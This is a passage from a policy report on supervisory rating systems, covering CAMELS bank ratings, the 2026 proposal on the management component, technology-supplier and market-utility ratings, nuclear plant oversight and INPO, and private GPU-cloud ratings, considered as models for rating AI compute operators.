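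The usual reply is that examiners can use judgment to catch what ratios miss. They may notice that a bank's loan officers are afraid of the chief executive, or that its largest borrower is about to lose a contract, long before either fact affects the accounts.

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues tested whether examiners' judgment is informative by studying the part of each rating that the accounts could not explain. If that part were only noise, it would not predict anything. They followed loans each bank had made before its examination, since a rating cannot change the quality of an old loan. Where examiners had been tougher than the accounts suggested, more of these loans went bad in the next quarter. Judgment therefore adds information, at least on average.

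Beyhaghi and colleagues, who all work for the Federal Reserve, also defend examiners' judgment. Their model explains 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Examiners' ratings differ more from the model's predictions when they visit in person, when they are based within 50 miles, and when the company is privately held and publishes less. The differences are tiny, about 0.03 points for an in-person visit or for being nearby. They are consistent with examiners using private information, but nearby examiners might also be more easily swayed by managers they know.

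A less favorable result of theirs is that when examiners were more lenient than the model predicted, the company's bad loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points, against an average of 1.3 percent. If examiners had been lenient because of good news missing from the accounts, bad loans should have fallen. Either the leniency was a mistake or it encouraged the company to take more risks.

In *Noisy Experts?*, the examiners who departed furthest from the predicted ratings were no better at forecasting than the others, which suggests that using more discretion does not bring more insight. A composite calculated from the six component ratings with fixed weights predicted changes in loan quality slightly better than the examiners' own composites did. The examiners' composites were better at predicting the bank's next rating, but that is a weak test because the next examiner knows the previous rating.

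Replacing examiners altogether is harder to justify. The actual ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula based only on the accounts. *Weighted Noise*, a revised version of the paper, adds a comparison with machine-learning models, which beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but could not reproduce them. Examiners should probably keep their discretion over what they observe, with tighter limits on how they combine it into a single number.

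The studies establish that ratings contain private information and that examiners differ. They show much less about consistency at the largest banks, which both rotation studies leave out. They also do not show what a bank's correct rating would have been, because regulators have never specified exactly what outcome a rating should predict, or how far ahead. The most direct test of consistency would be to have two examiners rate the same bank at the same time, which none of the studies did. The agencies could arrange this for a sample of banks. A regulator of compute operators could run such a test from the first year because, unlike a test of prediction, it needs no record of failures.

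### Appealing a rating

The 1994 law that introduced the rotation also requires each federal banking agency to offer banks an independent internal appeal against important supervisory decisions, including ratings. The reviewing official must not report to the one who made the decision, and the agency must protect the bank from retaliation by examiners.

The agencies handle rating appeals differently. A national bank can appeal to the OCC's ombudsman, who works outside the supervision department. The Federal Reserve appoints a panel of people who had no part in the original decision. At the FDIC, the bank first asks a senior supervision official to reconsider, and the agency has changed its position more than once on whether its own senior officials or a separate office should hear the final appeal. The disputed rating generally stays in force during the appeal.

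Few banks appeal, and most published decisions leave the examiners' ratings in place. It is hard to tell from this how often examiners are wrong. Banks may accept their ratings, or they may decide that an appeal would cost more than the downgrade. Some probably worry about upsetting examiners who will be back within 18 months, despite legal protections against retaliation. Because ratings are secret, a bank also has little chance of proving that another examiner would have given it a better rating. Banks don't appeal ratings that are too generous, such as a 1 that should have been a 2, so appeals don't correct those errors.

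## The weight given to management

Bankers who call the ratings subjective are usually complaining about the management rating. Examiners can check their view of a bank's capital or loans against figures, but their view of its directors and managers rests largely on interviews, board minutes and the state of the bank's controls. A 3 for management is enough to put a small bank back on the annual examination cycle and end its "well managed" status, even if its composite rating is still a 2.

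### How management enters the composite

The 1996 definitions list twelve evaluation factors for management, including board oversight, succession plans, the bank's response to auditors and its willingness to serve its community. Another is the bank's overall performance, which the other five components already cover.

Managers' abilities count in those five components too. When examiners rate liquidity, for example, they must consider how capably managers "identify, measure, monitor, and control" the bank's liquidity position. The other financial components contain similar language, so weak managers can lower all six ratings before the examiner assigns the composite rating.

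The 1996 text tells examiners to give management "special consideration" when they assign the composite rating. The council's reason was that managers' ability to deal with changing conditions and new risks is a strong indicator of how much supervision a bank needs. It did not specify how much extra weight management should get, so one examiner might use the management rating only to settle a close call between a 2 and a 3, while another might let it decide the composite.

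Much of the evidence against managers comes from specialty reviews, which cover areas such as consumer protection, community lending, trust business and some securities activities. According to the Federal Register notice, findings from these reviews can contribute to a downgrade even when they reflect no material financial risk. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) adds that reviews of consumer compliance, money-laundering controls and information systems have often influenced management downgrades at otherwise financially sound banks.

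Suppose a bank's software flags suspicious payments faster than its staff can review them. The specialists report the backlog, and the examiner-in-charge lowers the management rating to 3. Because management receives special consideration in the composite rating, the composite may also fall to 3. The bank would then lose its right to expand without prior approval, even if it is profitable, has plenty of capital and has not yet lost any money because of the backlog.

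### What the agencies' analysis can show

Before drafting the 2026 proposal, the agencies analyzed ratings from 2000 to 2025. They found that component and composite ratings generally moved together, although the correlation varied significantly over time. Management appeared to be the most influential component, particularly in recent years. The notice gives no figures and does not explain how the agencies measured influence.

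Under the 1996 text, management should have some extra influence on the composite rating. But that text stayed the same throughout the period, so it cannot explain why management became more influential. Examiners may have grown stricter about controls, as many bankers believe. Or the other ratings may have varied less, which would raise management's correlation with the composite even if examiners gave it no more weight than before.

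A simplified example shows how. Suppose the composite were the plain average of the six components, and the six scores varied independently from bank to bank. The correlation between one component and the composite would then be:

σᵢ ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that component's scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If all six spread equally, each has a correlation of 0.41 with the composite. Now suppose that times are good and nearly every bank has strong capital and few bad loans. If the standard deviation is 0.6 for management and 0.2 for each of the others, management's correlation rises to 0.80 and the others' falls to 0.27. Every component still has a weight of exactly one-sixth.

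Real component scores do not vary independently, which makes the correlation still harder to interpret. Bad managers tend to make bad loans, so a low management score often accompanies low scores elsewhere. An examiner might also choose the composite first and then a management rating to match, reasoning that a bank in good shape must be well run. The management rating would then correlate perfectly with the composite without having influenced it.

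A better test would compare banks with identical scores on the five financial components but different management scores. The difference in their composite ratings would show how much weight examiners give management, and the difference in their later failure rates would show whether that weight is justified. The agencies have the data for both comparisons, but the notice reports neither. The research on individual examiners found that fixed weights predicted loan quality slightly better than examiners' composites did. This suggests that examiners combine the components imperfectly, but not that they overweight management in particular.

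Large banks offer a cruder comparison. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision and the chair of the council, has complained that the Federal Reserve considered two-thirds of them not well managed although most were financially sound and well capitalized, according to National Mortgage News' *Bowman's reform agenda targets ratings, supervision, capital*. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its separate rating system for these banks. Bowman (2026) explains in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* that a single component no longer decides whether a large bank counts as well managed. The share of large banks that count as well managed has since risen to about 80 percent. Such a fast rise is probably due more to the new definition than to better managers.

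Bowman treats the old mismatch between banks' finances and their management ratings as a sign that the ratings were wrong. It could also mean that examiners were finding weaknesses before they caused financial damage. Only the banks' later performance could show which explanation is right, and the examiners' warnings may have changed that performance.

### The May 2026 proposal

The council's proposal would keep the six components and the five-point scale but make it harder to mark a bank down for how it is run. FDIC Chairman Travis Hill says the aim is to shift emphasis from a bank's process for managing risks to what materially affects its financial condition, according to ABA Banking Journal.

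The sentence on special consideration would be removed, so examiners would no longer have a standing instruction to favor management. They could still weight components differently depending on the bank, and management might remain decisive in particular cases.

The council would cut the list of management factors from twelve to eight by deleting management depth and succession, responsiveness to auditors and supervisors, willingness to serve the community, and the bank's overall performance. It would keep dominance by one person and excessive pay, although it asks commenters how far examiners should consider either.

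The biggest change is that examiners could generally rate management 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness results in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could still assign a 3 without such a risk if the bank's financial or regulatory reports are unreliable, if it has failed to safeguard its assets, or if it is significantly out of compliance with the law.

Specialty findings would face a similar test, but the notice describes it in two ways. Under the council's explanation, a finding counts if it affects the bank's overall financial condition, represents a material financial risk or reflects significant noncompliance. The proposed text of the rating system omits noncompliance. A serious breach of consumer law that cost the bank little would therefore fail the test in the proposed text, yet it could still justify a 3 under the definition of the management rating.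 The final version will need to resolve this, because many of the disputed downgrades begin in compliance reviews.

The composite definitions would also change. A composite of 3 would require less than satisfactory financial performance, inadequate risk management that results in material financial risk, or significant noncompliance. A 4 would require "deficient" financial performance, and a 5 would require "critically deficient" performance. The new definitions would drop a current criterion, whether managers are able and willing to fix the bank's problems.

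It is unclear when this allows a composite of 4. The explanation says that weak risk management could not support a 4 unless it leads to visible financial deterioration or material financial risk, which implies that a large enough risk might be sufficient. But the definition describes banks rated 4 as having deficient financial performance. The bank in the earlier example, with a 4 for liquidity and a 2 for everything else, may still be earning good profits when its depositors start to leave. Whether it could receive a composite of 4 would depend on whether examiners treat a shortage of cash as poor "performance."

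### A sound bank with poor controls

The table shows how examiners might rate management at a hypothetical bank with $4 billion in assets and a 2 on all five financial components. It covers four weaknesses, each found on its own.

| Weakness | Under the 1996 text | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has ignored auditors' warnings about its computer systems, but a serious loss is unlikely | 3 is possible | Generally 2 |
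| The bank has a long backlog of unreviewed money-laundering alerts | 3 is possible | 3 if the noncompliance is significant or the financial risk is material |
| The bank's reports to regulators are unreliable | 3 is likely | 3 is still possible, whatever the financial risk |
| Nobody has tested the model the bank uses to measure a large exposure to interest rates | 3 is possible | 3 if examiners can show that the risk is material |

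The new text would make a difference for the first weakness. The bank could keep the privileges that a 3 for management takes away, even though its computer systems would be the same. Today the examiner could also give the bank a composite of 3, after special consideration of managers who ignore their own auditors, but that would be hard to justify under the proposal.

Supervisors might also be unable to make a bank fix its systems, since the new OCC and FDIC rule lets banks ignore observations about lesser weaknesses. For now, examiners can still lower a bank's management rating for such a weakness. The proposal would mostly end this by adding the materiality threshold and deleting the factor on responsiveness. A bank could then leave a small problem alone for years without any effect on its rating, until the problem grew large enough to meet the threshold.

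Deleting the responsiveness factor matters less for serious problems. If a bank ignores a matter requiring attention, examiners could often justify a rating of 3 based on the underlying problem alone.

The last row makes the proposal look more lenient toward the bank than it is. The proposal keeps risk controls in the financial components, where the definitions set no separate materiality threshold. Examiners could give the bank a 3 for sensitivity to market risk because its "market risk management practices are inadequate," and could still give it a 3 for asset quality because of careless lending. They may hesitate, because the council wants financial condition and material risks to predominate in every rating. Even so, weaknesses specific to one financial component would remain easier to reflect in a rating than those that affect the whole bank, such as poor cybersecurity or having no one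 able to replace the chief executive.

### Double counting and the case for dropping the component

The banking industry has urged regulators to set sharper limits on downgrades and perhaps to abolish the management rating, according to Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*. The case for abolition is that good management eventually shows in a bank's capital, loans and liquidity, which are already rated. A separate management score therefore repeats those ratings, except where it depends on an examiner's opinion of how a bank ought to be run.

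Comptroller Gould makes a narrower complaint about double counting. Gould supports the direction of the proposal but wants every component to provide "distinct, incremental value," and believes that the management rating has historically repeated deficiencies already scored elsewhere. For example, if a bank makes too many risky construction loans, the examiner might give it a 3 for asset quality and then a 3 for management because the managers approved the loans. The composite then counts the same mistake twice and gives special consideration to the management rating.

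The council's draft would reduce the overlap by removing the bank's overall performance from the management factors and replacing the general language about managers' abilities in the other components with specific practices, such as cash-flow forecasting in the liquidity component. Debevoise reads the second change as an attempt to limit both double counting and examiners' discretion.

But the materiality threshold would work against this. A weakness serious enough to create material financial risk will usually show up in at least one of the financial components, since they cover the main ways a bank can lose money. If examiners can give management a 3 only in such cases, the management rating will repeat the other ratings more often than it does now. The management rating is most informative when it differs from the others, as when a bank has good finances but alarming managers, and the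 threshold would make those ratings harder to assign.

The council goes further in one of its questions to commenters, asking whether a less than satisfactory management rating should be "rare," and require additional justification, when all the other components are satisfactory. If the final version adopts that expectation, the management rating will follow the other five so closely that it will be hard to justify assigning it. The council would better answer Gould's objection by asking examiners to identify what a poor management rating adds to the other five.

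The council also asks whether examiners should have to justify a composite that depends mainly on one component. Gould would accept such a composite only in extenuating circumstances. The case for this rule is stronger, because it leaves the management rating free to differ and requires examiners to explain how they set the composite, the step where the research suggests they do worst. But the rule should not apply equally to every component. A bank about to run out of cash may deserve a poor composite for that reason alone, and the examiner should not have to search for a second problem.

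Abolishing the management rating would be legally simple in one respect, because the statute on "well managed" status refers to a management rating only if the bank has one. The composite rating would then determine that status. The FDIC would have to redistribute the one-quarter weight that management has in its insurance formula. Examiners could still take poor management into account in the composite, and banks might find this worse because they would no longer have a separate score to show that management was the reason.

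### Lost warning signs

Rossi (2026) argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The concern is mainly timing, because examiners who must wait until a weakness creates a financial risk they can prove may lose the months when it would have been easiest to fix.

The record of past ratings gives this argument some support. Correia and colleagues found that examiners already seem to give too little weight to rapid loan growth, and tying ratings more closely to present financial condition could make that mistake more common. But the instruction to give management special consideration was in force throughout the lending boom before 2008, when poor ratings were rare. The extra weight on management helped little when examiners did not lower the management rating.

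Silicon Valley Bank is the obvious test case, and both sides can cite it. If *Noisy Experts?* is right about the bank's last ratings, management was the only component whose rating signaled a problem before the bank failed. The expectation the council is considering would have required additional justification for that management rating of 3.

Bowman draws the opposite lesson. In a speech on October 14, reported in The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*, Bowman said supervisors had known about Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before it failed. Between 2019 and the failure, they issued 54 findings requiring the bank's attention, but according to Bowman, none addressed those two risks. On this view, examiners spent their time on lesser matters and had too little left for the serious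 risks they already knew about.

The 54 findings are better evidence that supervisors had the wrong priorities than that they gave management too much weight. Supervisors told the bank's directors that it was badly run by giving management a 3, but they gave liquidity and market risk 2s, which implied that its two fatal weaknesses were under control. More accurate scores on those two components would have helped more than a different weight on management. Delay was also part of the problem, and new rating definitions would do little to fix it. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that an independent review Bowman commissioned found that examiners were slow to act. Bowman blames committees that let everyone avoid responsibility and plans to put five regional leaders in charge instead.

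### A threshold nobody has defined

The proposal depends on the phrase "material financial risk," which the council does not define. Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected to this in their comments, warning that the legal ambiguity would cause problems for banks and regulators later.

The proposal does not tell examiners how to weigh the probability of a loss against its size, so two similar banks could get different ratings depending on who examines them. For example, a bank with weak anti-money-laundering controls may never lose money because of them, or it may one day pay a fine large enough to wipe out a year's profits. One examiner could call that a material risk because the possible loss is so large, while another could dismiss it because the loss is unlikely.

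The agencies may also apply different tests. The OCC and FDIC rejected numerical thresholds in their joint rule, but the Federal Reserve has said it is developing quantitative tests for when a loss would significantly harm a bank's finances, as Debevoise notes. Credit unions and many state banking departments have their own supervisors and procedures. The rating system is supposed to be uniform, and the council is the natural body to settle on one meaning.

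A numerical threshold would make ratings more consistent but would work poorly for some risks. Examiners can estimate what a rise in interest rates would cost a bank, but they have no comparable way to estimate the losses caused by a chief executive whom nobody dares to contradict. A list of worked examples, like those the OCC and FDIC give for cybersecurity, might be more useful than a number or a general definition.

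In testimony republished by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Bowman told Congress that the revision would replace subjective assessments of management with measurable factors. Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026) quotes Bowman as calling it a "decisive shift" toward quantitative factors, among other things. The proposed text offers little support for this, since it contains no metrics for management and examiners would still have to judge the "level and quality" of oversight and the "effectiveness" of controls.

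The council would even delete one of the easiest factors to measure. An examiner can count how many audit findings a bank has received, how many it has fixed and how long each fix took. Bankers can dispute what this record means, but they can hardly call it subjective. There may be good reasons to remove the factor, for example if examiners used it to punish banks for ignoring trivial advice, but removing it would not make the rating more objective.

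Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, would keep the assessment of management but improve how examiners make it. Regulators would work with banks and others to agree on what evidence to collect, how to analyze it and which illustrative metrics to use. These might include how long bad news takes to reach the board or the turnover among risk officers. Banks would learn to manage the figures that examiners tracked, so the metrics could not replace judgment. They would at least give different examiners the same evidence to start from, and the agencies could later check which measures had predicted trouble.

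### Where the revision stands

The council does not appear to have adopted a final version by the start of December 2026, so the instruction to give management special consideration remains in force. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, Bowman said in a speech on October 6 that under the revision, management would no longer determine the composite rating by itself.

Once the council finishes, each agency will have to put the new definitions into its own examination program. Debevoise expects the change to last longer than recent reforms by one or two agencies, because revising CAMELS takes cooperation among the council's federal and state members. If the new threshold turns out to hide early signs of trouble, a future council would need the same cooperation to reverse the change.

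## Ratings of technology suppliers and other infrastructure operators

American bank regulators also rate nonbank companies, such as those that process payments or store records for banks. Such a company can do great harm by losing data, shutting down or letting in a thief, however much capital it has. The operator of an AI data center would pose similar dangers, so these ratings are a closer model for it than CAMELS.

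### Technology suppliers

The agencies rate technology suppliers under the Uniform Rating System for Information Technology (URSIT), which the FFIEC issued in January 1999. They use the same system for banks' own technology. In 2021 the FDIC alone conducted 1,271 URSIT examinations at banks, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Cloud Report*. URSIT has four components and a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table draws on the definitions in the Federal Reserve's *Rating Systems*.

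| Component | What examiners assess | What could turn a 2 into a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Whether auditors find weaknesses and report them independently | The auditors' independence is in doubt, so examiners must be cautious about relying on their work |
| Management | How well directors and managers control technology risks, and whether a supplier is financially viable | Managers take too long to fix known problems, or choose the wrong fix |
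| Development and acquisition | How the firm chooses, builds and changes its systems | Projects often run late, and the people who check the software may answer to those who wrote it |
| Support and delivery | Reliability, security and recovery from disruption | The firm tests its recovery plan, but often fails to restore its systems |

As with CAMELS, the composite is a judgment, not an average of the component ratings. Under the guidance, examiners should normally assign a composite of 3 or worse if a firm's auditors are inadequate, because nobody can then readily verify that its systems are sound. This is a sensible rule for any rating that relies on the firm's own records. An operator with unreliable access logs should not get a good score for access control just because the logs show no intruders.

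Supervisors respond to each composite rating much as they do under CAMELS. The supplier's board learns the ratings from a letter that accompanies the examination report. Client banks can request the report if the composite is 1, 2 or 3. If it is 4 or 5, the agencies send them the report automatically, though procedures vary by agency, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Significant Service Provider Examination Program* (2025). A bank that receives a report it did not request can therefore guess that the composite is 4 or 5.

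Telling customers about a supplier's poor rating is a useful sanction if they can leave. A bank can drop a small software vendor fairly easily, but financial firms the Treasury interviewed estimated that moving a complex workload to another cloud provider would take months or even years. Switching might be equally hard for an AI developer in the middle of a training run.

### Examining cloud providers

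The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the OCC authority to examine services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them "on its own premises." Congress wrote the law with check sorting and bookkeeping in mind, but the agencies also apply it to data processing and cloud computing.

In April 2019, Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia and looked at the company's resilience and backup systems. Risk.net's *Fed hiring more staff to examine cloud providers* describes this as the first formal examination of a cloud provider. The examiners could read some documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulators Inspected Amazon Cloud Unit When Capital One Breach Was Underway* (2019). When they later asked for more documents, Amazon demanded to know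 how the regulator would store and use its data, who would see it and for how long, Banking Dive reports.

The inspector general's 2025 audit lists cloud services among the businesses that the agencies have recently examined, which confirms that the visit was not an isolated case. The audit does not name any company. Examinations of the largest suppliers generally end with URSIT ratings, so the agencies have very probably rated at least one cloud provider. Whether they have rated Amazon, and with what score, is not public.

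The act would do little to help a regulator of AI computing, however. The Treasury explains that the agencies' authority does not extend to services for customers outside the act, or to the supplier more generally. Suppose one company runs a bank's deposit system in one hall of a data center and rents 50,000 accelerators to an AI developer in the next. Bank examiners could ask about the guards at the gate, because they protect the bank's data, but would have no authority to ask who the AI developer is or what it is training.

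A bank can also use its contract with a supplier to require the supplier to accept visits from regulators. But some financial regulators told the Treasury that contracts may be less effective than statutory authority. The credit-union regulator had temporary power to examine suppliers before 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, but that power expired in 2001.

### What the audits found

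Between 2020 and 2023 the agencies examined "significant" suppliers, the large and complex ones, 55 times and smaller regional suppliers 118 times. Only 16 companies were classed as significant, and some of them served more than 4,200 banks. The agencies examine significant suppliers every year and regional ones every two to four years or less often.

The FDIC Office of Inspector General could not determine whether the examinations of significant suppliers work, because the FDIC had never defined what the program should achieve or how to measure it. FDIC officials described their main fear, that a supplier's failure will bring down one or more banks, but they had not turned it into a measurable goal. The auditors also found the method for choosing which suppliers to examine "highly subjective" and poorly documented. The agencies were working on a better method, which would rank suppliers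 by factors such as the number of client banks, the payments they process and how easily another firm could replace them.

Banks complained that the reports were hard to get and out of date when they arrived. The FDIC now tells its regional offices to try to answer each request within 45 days. This target addresses the FDIC's own delay but not the age of the examination, and an examination's age matters more for computer security than for most things a bank examiner reviews.

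Ratings of banks' own technology have had problems too. An earlier audit by the inspector general found that FDIC examiners had not completed the procedures required to support their findings and URSIT ratings, according to MSSP Alert's *Financial Watchdog Warns FDIC of Cyber Defense Shortcomings*. Three of the examination program's four core modules also did not reflect current federal guidance. Neither audit shows that the ratings were wrong, but researchers have studied whether CAMELS ratings predict bank failures, and there is no similar research on URSIT. The agencies have used the system for more than 25 years without publishing evidence that a supplier rated 4 is more likely to suffer a serious outage or breach than one rated 2.

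CFO Dive reports that after the Amazon visit, two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, complained that the Bank Service Company Act gave the Federal Reserve only limited oversight and that an Amazon employee had "chaperoned" the examiners. They wanted regulators to consider treating the large cloud providers as systemically important financial market utilities, a status that brings much closer supervision and, at some firms, a different rating.

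### Financial market utilities

Financial market utilities are the systems through which banks and investors pay each other and complete trades. Since October 2016, the Federal Reserve has rated those it supervises under a system named ORSOM after its five categories: organization; risk management; settlement; operational risk and information technology; and market support, access and transparency. The Federal Register's *Supervisory Rating System for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2016) sets out the definitions. The scale is again 1 to 5, and supervisors report the ratings to the firm's managers and board every year.

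ORSOM has a narrower purpose than CAMELS. It measures how well a firm meets existing standards, mainly those in the Federal Reserve's Regulation HH. A firm rated 1 in a category observes all the key standards. A firm rated 3 broadly observes most of them but may only partly observe some, and a firm rated 5 does not observe key standards at all. Examiners still exercise judgment, but the firm can look up the standards they apply.

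When a category contains problems of different severity, supervisors typically base its rating on the most serious one. For example, a payment system might meet most of the standards for settlement but only partly meet the one on finality, the point at which a payment becomes irrevocable. Its settlement rating should reflect that weakness, because finality is essential to a payment system. Supervisors also do not calculate the composite rating by averaging the category ratings.

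A poor ORSOM rating can lead supervisors to issue a finding, negotiate an agreement or take enforcement action, but it has no automatic consequences, such as the loss of a legal privilege when a rating falls from 2 to 3. The Federal Reserve gave this as its reason for not setting up a formal appeals process. Both organizations that commented on the proposal worried that ratings would depend too much on supervisors' judgment. The Federal Reserve still lets supervisors use their judgment but agreed that they should explain it.

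ORSOM initially covered only five payment and securities systems. The Federal Reserve Banks own two of them, the Fedwire services for funds and for securities, so the Federal Reserve rates its own operations on the same scale as private ones. There were too few firms and failures to test statistically whether the ratings predict anything. A regulator of frontier compute facilities would have the same problem, so it should probably rely on written standards, as ORSOM does. It would first have to write them, because data centers have no equivalent of Regulation HH.

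### Why nuclear regulators gave up broad ratings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded nuclear plants in more than one way. In the 1970s it used letter grades, with C the lowest. Three Mile Island got Bs shortly before its partial meltdown in 1979, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC.

After the accident the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 18 to 24 months, its staff reviewed each plant and scored it in a few broad areas. In the system's final years these were operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support, and the scores were 1 (superior), 2 (good) and 3 (acceptable). The NRC published the results. Its senior managers also met regularly to decide which plants to put on a "Watch List" of plants with problems.

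By the late 1990s, hardly anyone defended the arrangement. The NRC's own staff concluded that its oversight did not always focus on the most important safety issues, duplicated work and was "frequently subjective" (NRC, 1999). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced the subjectivity to the rules, pointing out in a January 1999 overview that the NRC had never defined the conditions necessary for a plant's safety. Inspectors therefore had no definite standard to compare a plant with. GAO also considered the NRC slow to make plants fix their problems.

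The Watch List had similar faults. The NRC hired the consultants Arthur Andersen to review how its managers chose plants for the list, and they found ten unlisted plants with performance indicators similar to those of listed plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013) quotes from the 1997 GAO report that included this finding. Several current and former inspectors also told GAO that they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one.

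Bankers make many of the same complaints about the CAMELS management rating. The NRC's response went further than the bank council's 2026 proposal. In 2000 the NRC stopped giving plants broad scores and adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, which has three main parts.

Nuclear plants report performance indicators to the NRC every quarter, and fixed thresholds determine whether each one is rated green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of concern. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. More than 3 is white, more than 6 is yellow and more than 25 is red.

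**Graded findings.** Inspectors still visit, and the NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. When they find a deficiency, the agency estimates how much it raised the risk of an accident and assigns one of the same four colors. For many findings, the agency estimates the added probability per year of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green. Each tenfold step above that moves the finding up a color, so anything above one in ten thousand is red.

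Indicators and findings cover seven "cornerstones" of safety, such as emergency preparedness and security. The NRC uses an action matrix to decide how to respond based on the combination of their colors. The table shows a simplified version.

| Column | Typical results | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white | An extra inspection to check that the plant has found the cause |
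| 3 | One yellow, or three white in one broad area | A wider inspection of causes, and more senior officials become involved |
| 4 | One red, several yellow, or problems that persist | A large inspection of the whole plant, often with binding commitments or an order |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the plant can operate safely | The plant may not operate |

Officials must estimate the risk of each deficiency, but they never have to decide whether a plant is "good." The colors they assign largely determine the response, so plant owners can predict what will happen after a second white finding. The public can see most of the results on the NRC's website, though the NRC publishes much less about security findings because the details could help an attacker.

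### How well the new process worked

David Lochbaum, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the new design "fundamentally sound" on paper but added that the old process had looked sound on paper too (*Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*).

A decade later, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) was more critical. It calculated that nearly 20 percent of operating reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the previous ten years outside the matrix's first column. It had made a similar criticism of the old system, under which the Dresden plant in Illinois was on the Watch List for eight of SALP's last ten years. The group concluded that neither system got problems fixed quickly. The figures only partly support that conclusion, because a plant that repeatedly leaves the first column may have fixed one problem and then developed another. A regulator that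 found no problems would also have produced better figures.

A more worrying case is Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's published results had been green. None of the indicators measured corrosion of the lid, and inspectors had seen signs of it without recognizing them. Systems built on indicators are likely to have this weakness, because they can measure expected dangers precisely and still miss those their designers did not think of.

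The new process did not make inspectors consistent either. GAO compared the number of less serious findings in the NRC's four regions from 2000 to 2012. The Associated Press reported in October 2013 that the West had more than two and a half times as many of these findings per reactor as the Southeast. It is more likely that inspectors differed in what they thought worth writing up than that Western plants were worse. The NRC had no equivalent of the rotation of bank examiners that let economists distinguish the effect of a strict examiner from that of a weak bank.

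A compute regulator could copy the matrix fairly easily, but the colors would be much harder to copy because AI has no agreed measure of risk like core damage frequency. For example, nobody can say how much an unlocked server cage raises the probability of frontier model theft.

### Ratings by the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies also rate each other, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, because they realized that an accident at any plant could close all the plants. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

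About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, for example during maintenance or in a control-room simulator, and compares what it sees with INPO's standards of excellence, which go beyond the NRC's minimum requirements. INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the rating and the report confidential, but announces the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where those with badly rated plants have to face peers whose businesses those plants endanger.

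The rating also reportedly affects what the companies pay for insurance. They buy cover for property damage and long outages from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that they own. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, reported in 2011 that the insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because the ratings are secret, outsiders cannot work out how much a downgrade adds to these premiums, although they can do so for deposit insurance.

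Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known account of INPO under pressure. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, it took its case to the owner's board and enlisted executives from other companies, and the owner's top managers left early in 1988. The episode shows that the industry could force out a company's leaders, but that INPO's ratings and private warnings were not enough until the government had closed the plant.

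American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They ran at less than 60 percent of capacity in 1980 and have averaged about 90 percent since the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also became stricter after 1979, and experienced operators bought many plants from weaker ones. Because INPO does not release its ratings, independent researchers cannot check whether plants rated 1 have fewer serious problems than those rated 3.

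AI computing has only some of the conditions that make INPO work. The operators are few and know each other, and a disaster at one facility could bring harsh regulation for all. But they compete for customers, whereas most electric companies in 1979 were local monopolies with little to lose from sharing what they knew. Compute operators also have no mutual insurer that makes each pay for the others' accidents.

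### Private ratings of GPU clouds and AI developers

SemiAnalysis, a private research firm that covers the chip industry, already rates companies that rent out GPUs, the accelerators that most AI developers use. Its ClusterMAX 2.0 ratings, released in November 2025, covered 84 providers and placed the best in four medal tiers, from platinum down to bronze. Only CoreWeave earned platinum.

SemiAnalysis rates providers in ten categories: security, lifecycle (the customer's experience from signing up to leaving), orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to machines), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. Its analysts test clusters themselves and interview customers. For security, they look for outside attestations, such as a SOC 2 audit of the provider's controls, and check whether customers' networks are properly isolated from one another.

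ClusterMAX's testing can reveal faults, such as dropped network connections, that a review of documents could miss. But SemiAnalysis can test only what a provider lets it use, and it has no right to read incident files, interview guards or inspect the records of other customers. It also sells research to the industry it rates, which creates a milder version of the credit-rating agencies' conflict of interest.

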